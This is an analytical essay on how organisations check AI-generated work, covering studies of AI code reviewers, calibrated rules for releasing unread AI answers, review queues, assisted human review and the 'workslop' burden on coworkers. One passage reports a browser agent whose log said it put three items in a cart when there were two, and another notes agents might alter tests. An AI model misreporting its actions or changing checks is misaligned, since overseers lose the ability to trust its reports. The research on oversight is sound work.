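Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, measured how many problems an AI reviewer misses. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 pieces of work that coding agents had produced for 113 tasks. They scored the reviews against a list of 882 problems that a model had drawn up by comparing the agents' work with reference solutions. On average, the reviewer found 23% of the problems without seeing how the agent had worked, and 30% with an organised summary of what the agent had done. For the 51 problems that made the work fail its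 tests, the summary raised the share found from 23% to 40%.

Some of the listed problems may be harmless differences from the reference solution, and the study doesn't show how many a human reviewer would have found. But Monperrus's case for ending routine human review depends on AI reviewers leaving little for people to find, and the AI reviewer in this study missed most of the problems that caused failures, even when it had the summary.

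### When tests can replace reading

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language, Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising. If the new version was about as long, the engineer would have had to read 34 lines a minute, day and night, to get through it in that time. One engineer can't have reviewed it line by line, so any assurance that it worked had to come mostly from automatic checks such as tests.

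Tests suit this kind of job unusually well because the old program already defines the correct behaviour. A team can run the same JavaScript on both versions and compare the results. The old version's tests were also written before the agent started, so they can't reflect its misunderstandings, although somebody has to make sure the agent doesn't change them.

New features, most reports and most customer emails have no older version to compare them with. Tests also don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. In METR's experiment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. Tests can therefore replace much of the reading when they cover nearly everything that matters about the result, which is more likely for a conversion than for new work.

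### Letting software choose what people check

An organisation can also release some of an AI system's work unread and send the rest to staff. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) developed a method for deciding what to release. In their system, one model answers a question and a second model scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to ten times. A release rule sets the passing score and the number of attempts. Answers that pass go out unread, and an expert takes over any task where no answer passes.

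To calibrate the rule, experts judge answers to a set of pilot tasks. Suppose the organisation will accept errors in at most 5% of released answers. For each possible rule, Cho and Sun count the answers it released (R) and how many of those were wrong (B). They calculate the chance of seeing B or fewer errors in R answers if the true error rate were 5%. If that chance is low enough, they approve the rule. They then choose the approved rule that releases the most answers.

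With three possible passing scores and 90% confidence overall, a chance of about 1.1% is low enough to approve a rule that allows all ten attempts. A rule can meet this standard with 88 released answers and no errors, or with 128 and one error. The calculation is similar to Lijo's audit rule but allows some errors, and its standard is stricter because the organisation is testing many rules at once.

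Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports. About 11% of answers were still wrong after ten attempts, so the organisation could not release every answer. The table compares their method with simpler rules that use only the second model's scores.

| Release rule | Answers released | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.95, three times in a row | 82.1% | 7.4% |
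| Score of at least 0.95, five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Perfect score, three times in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| Calibrated with 1,000 expert judgements | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated with 5,000 expert judgements | 24.2% | 1.2% |

The simpler rules either broke the 5% limit or released almost nothing. Calibration worked better but needed many judgements. With 1,000 judgements, it approved no rule in 27 of 30 trial runs, partly because the experts' effort was spread over several possible rules. Only about one judgement in eight concerned the rule that usually won, which required a perfect score once in ten attempts.

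If 5,000 judgements are extra work, and each takes as long as handling one ordinary task, the organisation has to process about 20,000 more tasks before it recovers the time. If staff were going to review those answers anyway, calibration adds little work beyond recording their verdicts. It also requires fewer judgements when the AI is more accurate. In simulations with a 10% error limit, it required 16,300 judgements when the true error rate was one percentage point below the limit, and 600 when it was five points below.

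The guarantee holds only if later tasks resemble the pilot tasks and nobody changes either model. It also assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. In the test on financial questions, Cho and Sun used the dataset's answers and grading software, with some manual checks, instead of a panel of experts.

Another approach is to send people the items on which two agents disagree. Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *EviSearch*. It fills in 133 facts about a clinical trial, such as its design and side effects, from the published report. One agent gets the whole report, including figures, while another has to search the text. A third agent decides on a value, and software then checks it against the cited page. If the first two agents disagree or the software can't confirm the value, the item goes into a queue for human review.

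The queue contained 15.6% of the items and 40% of the errors, and 27% of the queued items were wrong. For 1,000 items, those figures work out as follows.

| | Items | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 156 | 42 | 27% |
| Outside the queue | 844 | 63 | 7.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |

A reviewer who works through the queue finds an error in about one in four items, compared with one in ten if they pick items at random. But 63 of the 105 errors are in items that nobody reviews, where the error rate is 7.5%. That rate would be too high for the organisation in Cho and Sun's example.

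Ahuja and colleagues report that reviewing the queue would raise accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, with partial credit for partly correct items, if the reviewer fixed every queued error. They did not test this assumption with people. If the reviewer fixed only half the errors, accuracy would reach about 93.5%. Also reviewing the items that both agents left blank would raise accuracy to 98.04%, but the reviewer would then have to check 63.4% of the table.

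In another test, the software that rereads the page could reject values instead of only flagging them. Of the values it rejected, 53% were correct. It was better at showing which values people should check than at deciding which to reject.

### Helping people check

Software can also make the evidence easier to find while leaving every decision to a person. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this with debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. Before granting one, court staff must check that the company claiming the debt has met a list of legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers examined 188 cases where the court had granted judgment and found that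 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

Their tool is built on GPT-4.1, an older model. For each requirement, it recommends a decision and highlights the supporting passages in the file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. Students who had it spent 25.9% less time on the average requirement, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. On the five requirements with statistically significant time savings, they were 24% to 34% faster. On three requirements that involved searching the file for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment, they made at most about half as many errors.

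The court might not save as much time as the students did. The reported averages imply that students took about 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. Court staff already take only four minutes, so for them the assistant might mainly improve accuracy. The students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations but caught most of them. On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

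A Microsoft trial found a larger time saving with an agent that suggests changes to the rules about who can log in to a company's systems. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 freelancers, most with more than three years' relevant experience. Those with the agent scored 48% higher on four tasks and took 43% less time at equal accuracy. The 43% relies partly on an estimate of how long the others would have needed to do equally well. The measured average time was 35% lower with the agent, at about 40 minutes compared with 62.

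The trial doesn't show how carefully people checked the agent's suggestions. Someone who copied a good suggestion without reading it would have been fast and accurate. Bono and colleagues did not measure overreliance and do not report what participants did when the agent was wrong. In the hardest task, finding missing security rules, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, so many mistakes remained even with help.

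Three other Microsoft studies, each with 12 people, suggest that showing users an agent's steps can make them too trusting. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* began with an agent that lists everything it does in a web browser. Users found the list long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One user asked for a pizza and believed the agent's log, which recorded that it had put three items in the cart, when the cart contained only two.

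The second study compared three shorter displays. People found the most errors with a display that set out what the task required, fewer with citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The third study tested the improved interface described earlier. People who missed an error with it were more confident in the agent than those using the old display. The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

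Citations seem to have helped more in the court study, possibly because the law students knew which fact each requirement called for and could look for it in the file. A web agent can fail by never opening the right page, and users can't tell that from its citations. For example, when users asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent often failed to scroll through the appetiser section.

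### Who checks the checker

All of these systems need people to find out how often the software is wrong. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this entirely. A log shows how often answers pass the software's check, but two systems with identical logs can have very different error rates. Telling them apart requires judgements about the answers themselves.

Luo and colleagues' results offer weak evidence of the shared blind spots that Monperrus raised as a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 16% to 17% of the listed problems in its own code, compared with 24% to 28% in code by two other models. But its own code had about half as many listed problems, and those that remained may have been harder to find. GPT-5.6 Sol also drew up the list, so any problem the model couldn't recognise even with a reference solution would be missing from it.

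EviSearch gives clearer evidence because all its agents run on the same model. Their disagreements still revealed many errors, probably because one agent had the figures and the other didn't. Giving two copies of a model different information can therefore make their mistakes less alike. But more than half of the accuracy gap that remained after human review came from items that both agents had left blank, and those items never reached the review queue.

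Using different models might help, but reviewing only the items that software selects can't reveal the errors it overlooks. To find those errors, people have to check a random sample of the work that would otherwise go out unread. By Lijo's audit rule, this could mean checking a few hundred items after each major change to the models.

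## Who does the extra checking

The checking that software can't do often falls to someone other than the person who used the AI. In a case from Glean's survey report, retold in the Los Angeles Times, a junior software engineer named Robin pasted in thousands of lines of AI-generated code before going to bed. Part of the code was broken, and a senior engineer who was already behind on a deadline had to untangle it while Robin struggled to explain it.

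Robin's estimate of the time AI saved that day would have left out the senior engineer's hours. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier research on office software showing that this problem predates AI. That research found that a shared tool can benefit one person by giving work to another who gains nothing from it.

### What workslop costs

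In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but is too poor to use. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gives memos, reports and emails as examples. About 40% of the American desk workers surveyed said they had received some in the past month. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

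Those two costs don't match as worded. If 10,000 employees each lost $186 a month, the total would be $22 million a year, not $9 million. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average for all employees about $75 a month.

Even $9 million is probably far too high, because it counts the whole 1 hour and 51 minutes as lost time. BetterUp reports that this is only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher quoted by Jacobs, gives the same figure for the comparison with a sender who hadn't used AI.

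The $9 million estimate depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If recipients would have spent 91 minutes on it anyway, AI added 20 minutes and the estimate falls to about $1.6 million. If the sender would have needed 91 minutes to do the work properly, AI moved up to 91 minutes of work from the sender to the recipient and wasted another 20, plus any time the sender spent on the AI version. In that case, the sender saved most of the time the recipient lost.

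Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects more broadly that the survey asked about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and found unhelpful, but not about how much poor work colleagues had sent before they had AI, or how much good AI-assisted work respondents had received. People who send careless AI output might have sent careless work without AI. Collins also notes that about 10% of respondents said workslop made the sender seem more capable or trustworthy, which suggests that some weren't answering carefully.

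This is enough to reject the survey as an estimate of what AI costs a company, but the survey is still evidence that many workers end up finishing other people's AI-assisted work. AI could also increase careless work by making it quicker to produce, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show that.

*Workslop*, a later paper from the same project, reports a lower rate. Of 962 desk workers, 38% had received workslop, and they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. Averaged over all 962 workers, that is 1.3 hours a month, or 18 minutes a week. The workers in Glean's survey thought AI saved them 11 hours a week, so even if they overestimated tenfold, the saving would be larger than the loss from workslop. But workslop is only the bad work that recipients notice, so the 18 minutes leave out the time they spend reading AI-assisted work that turns out to be fine.

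More than half of the respondents (52.7%) admitted sending some workslop. This was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged it or felt less safe speaking up at work, so laziness alone doesn't explain it. The Guardian's *Bosses Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) describes a copywriter, Ken, whose chief executive laid off several colleagues and told the rest to use chatbots. The team then wrote first drafts quickly, but spent so long correcting them and reconciling conflicting output from their chatbots that Ken thought they would have been faster without AI.

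Other surveys have found similar rates, though none timed anyone. BetterUp and Stanford had repeated their survey in three countries by March 2026, and BetterUp reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month. Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 American workers for *Nearly Half of U.S. Workers Have Had to Fix a Coworker's AI-Generated Work* (2026), and 45% said they had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI. Only 7% said it happened regularly.

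Higher figures need more caution. Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026) reports an international study in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' flawed AI output, but this counts anyone who had ever done so, not just those who had done so in the past month. Zety's *AI "Workslop" Is Costing Workers Hours Each Week, New Report Finds* (2026), from a company that sells CV templates, reports that 66% of workers spend "up to six hours or more" a week correcting such errors, which could mean almost any amount of time.

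### Whether senior staff do more of it

Managers report more of this work than non-managers. In BetterUp's survey, 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of non-managers. Founder Reports found that 57% of managers and executives had fixed a colleague's AI-assisted work, compared with 38% of other staff. The rate was 53% for ordinary managers and 61% to 65% for the levels above them.

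Managers also see work from more people, so they are more likely to come across at least one bad example. Neither survey shows how many hours each group spends fixing work. Founder Reports' percentages imply that managers and executives were about 37% of the sample and 47% of those who had fixed something, so ordinary staff were slightly more than half of that group. In BetterUp's survey, 40% of workslop passed between peers, 19% went up to managers, and 16% went from managers down to their teams.

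Software offers better evidence because repositories record who reviewed what. Core developers did the extra review in the open-source projects that Xu and colleagues studied, and most reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied already knew the code. These reviewers are experienced, though not necessarily senior in rank.

Some developers check their own agents' work, which saves their colleagues the work but means nobody independent reviews it. There seem to be no comparable records for offices without something like a pull request, and the claim that senior staff do more of the checking is based on surveys.

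News Ghana's *AI Content Boom Hides Growing Cleanup Costs for Firms* describes a 2026 paper on software development that compares the problem to a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each bears only a small part of the harm. Here the shared resource is reviewers' attention. A developer who submits ten AI-written changes instead of five gets credit for all ten, but colleagues have to read them. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about "slop grenades", meaning unreviewed AI output that is passed on to coworkers.

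Labelling AI-assisted work would help recipients decide how closely to read it, but it also gives them more checking to do and gives senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In Founder Reports' survey, 77% of workers said they review work more carefully when they know AI was involved, and 43% said they trust it less. Choudhuri and colleagues cite experiments and surveys in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less or seemed less competent.

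### What Amazon did and did not require

In March 2026, Amazon appeared to make senior engineers responsible for their junior colleagues' AI-assisted work. The company disputes this, though the story is often told as an established fact.

Junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon were told that an engineer senior to them would have to sign off any AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff this in a briefing note for a meeting of engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the month of the meeting, Amazon's shopping site had gone down for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to check out.

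Amazon published a statement denying reports that engineers who use AI tools face new approval requirements. It also told Rogelberg (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

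Other reports suggest that Amazon did increase review in some form. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

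Amazon's denial is compatible with the reset. In NDTV's account, the reset requires two reviews of every change to a critical system, with no limit to AI-assisted changes and no requirement that the reviewers be senior. The sign-off rule could also have been a proposal that Amazon dropped or never enforced. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, which is good evidence that a senior executive announced the rule internally, but not that engineers ever had to follow it.

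Nobody has published how much time the extra reviews took. If one reviewer was enough before, the reset would have doubled the number of reviews per change on those systems. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Several of its engineers told the Financial Times that their teams were dealing with more urgent incidents each day because of the job cuts, though Amazon denies that the cuts caused more outages.

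### When people give themselves more to do

Someone can work longer hours after adopting AI without checking anything for a colleague. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw this at an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the company two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed about 40 people, including engineers and designers.

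According to Counts, of Berkeley's business school, AI did not free up employees' time. They worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers describe people running several agents at once, reviving tasks they had long put off, and writing code by hand while AI produced another version. They did this partly because AI felt like a partner that could help them get through their work.

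This growth in ambition affects an organisation differently from checking imposed by others. Suppose an agent saves a designer five hours a week, and the designer spends seven hours on a prototype that nobody would otherwise have built. The designer's week is two hours longer, but the company has a prototype. If the designer spends those seven hours checking a colleague's reports instead, the company may have nothing new to show for them. Both cases would count as the same problem in a survey that asked only whether AI had increased workload. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a 47-country survey in which more than a quarter of workers reported an increase in workload, pressure or time on mundane tasks.

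When people use AI to take on more work, their colleagues can end up checking it. Ranganathan and Ye's article in Harvard Business Review describes engineers who spent more time reviewing and correcting AI-assisted code by colleagues from outside engineering. People who take on extra work "without being asked" may still feel pressure to keep up with colleagues who are producing more.

The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused. The two kinds of extra work are also hard to separate in larger datasets. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees. After they adopted AI, their time on email and messaging more than doubled, and their time on uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Some of those messages could be about correcting AI output, or equally about new projects.

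In a much larger study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves. Teachers, for example, now had to work out whether students had used a chatbot for their homework. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly an hour a week. Neither earnings nor recorded hours changed measurably in any occupation, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

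The apparent conflict with the Berkeley study may partly reflect the use of recorded hours, which can miss unpaid evening work, where much of the extra work at a technology company might go. The Danish workers were also using early chatbots in ordinary jobs, whereas some of the Berkeley company's staff were running several agents at once. The Danish results are therefore better evidence about the typical worker in 2024 than about people who supervise agents in 2026.

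### Whether employers count checking as work

The Danish data show no sign that people who check AI output earn more, as they might if employers had begun to treat checking as a valuable skill, but the data cover everyone who used chatbots and not reviewers in particular. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers behind Glean's survey, told the Los Angeles Times that employers now expect ordinary staff to manage AI tools and agents, and to produce much more, without allowing for the work that managing them takes. Jasmine Escalera, Zety's career expert, says that job descriptions and performance reviews rarely mention fixing workslop. Both claims are plausible, but neither Leonardi nor Escalera gives a count of job descriptions to support them.

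Some workers are paid for the extra checking. Alibaba paid its customer service workers for every chat they supervised, including those the agent finished alone. Southern reports rising demand for AI clean-up work on freelance marketplaces, where clients pay for it explicitly. A company that gives the same work to an employee on a fixed salary may never see the cost.

It is easier to hand a task to AI than to hand over accountability for it. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey at Microsoft, respondents explained why they wanted less of certain qualities, such as owning the outcome, from AI than from a colleague. In 59% of these explanations, they said that accountability had to stay with people. Staff who take this view will probably keep checking AI's work even if their employer gives them no time for it.

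Having staff spend less time producing work and more time judging it can still benefit an organisation. Suppose an agent saves a junior employee six hours, and a senior colleague spends one extra hour reviewing the result. Even if the senior colleague's time costs twice as much, the organisation gains the equivalent of four junior hours. Zapier, which sells automation software, found that 92% of workers felt AI made them more productive despite the clean-up, according to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*. Zapier's Emily Mabie argues that the companies with the best results invest in training and in giving AI the context it needs.

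The organisation loses money when the sender skips a check that they could have done at a lower cost in wages than the recipient. On the second reading of BetterUp's figures, a sender saves at most 91 minutes and the recipient spends 111, so the organisation loses at least 20 minutes. If the recipient is a manager who earns 50% more, those 111 minutes cost as much as 166 of the sender's. The sender usually knows what the work is for and where the facts came from, so they should be able to find many mistakes faster than someone seeing it for the first time. But Kelly Cashin, a freelance product designer interviewed by the Guardian, has asked colleagues about confusing work and had them reply that they weren't sure what the AI meant, which left Cashin to work it out from scratch.

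Reviewers can appear to perform poorly even when their extra work benefits the organisation overall. A manager who judged the core developers in Xu and colleagues' study by how much code they wrote themselves would have rated them lower because of the reviewing that let everyone else speed up.
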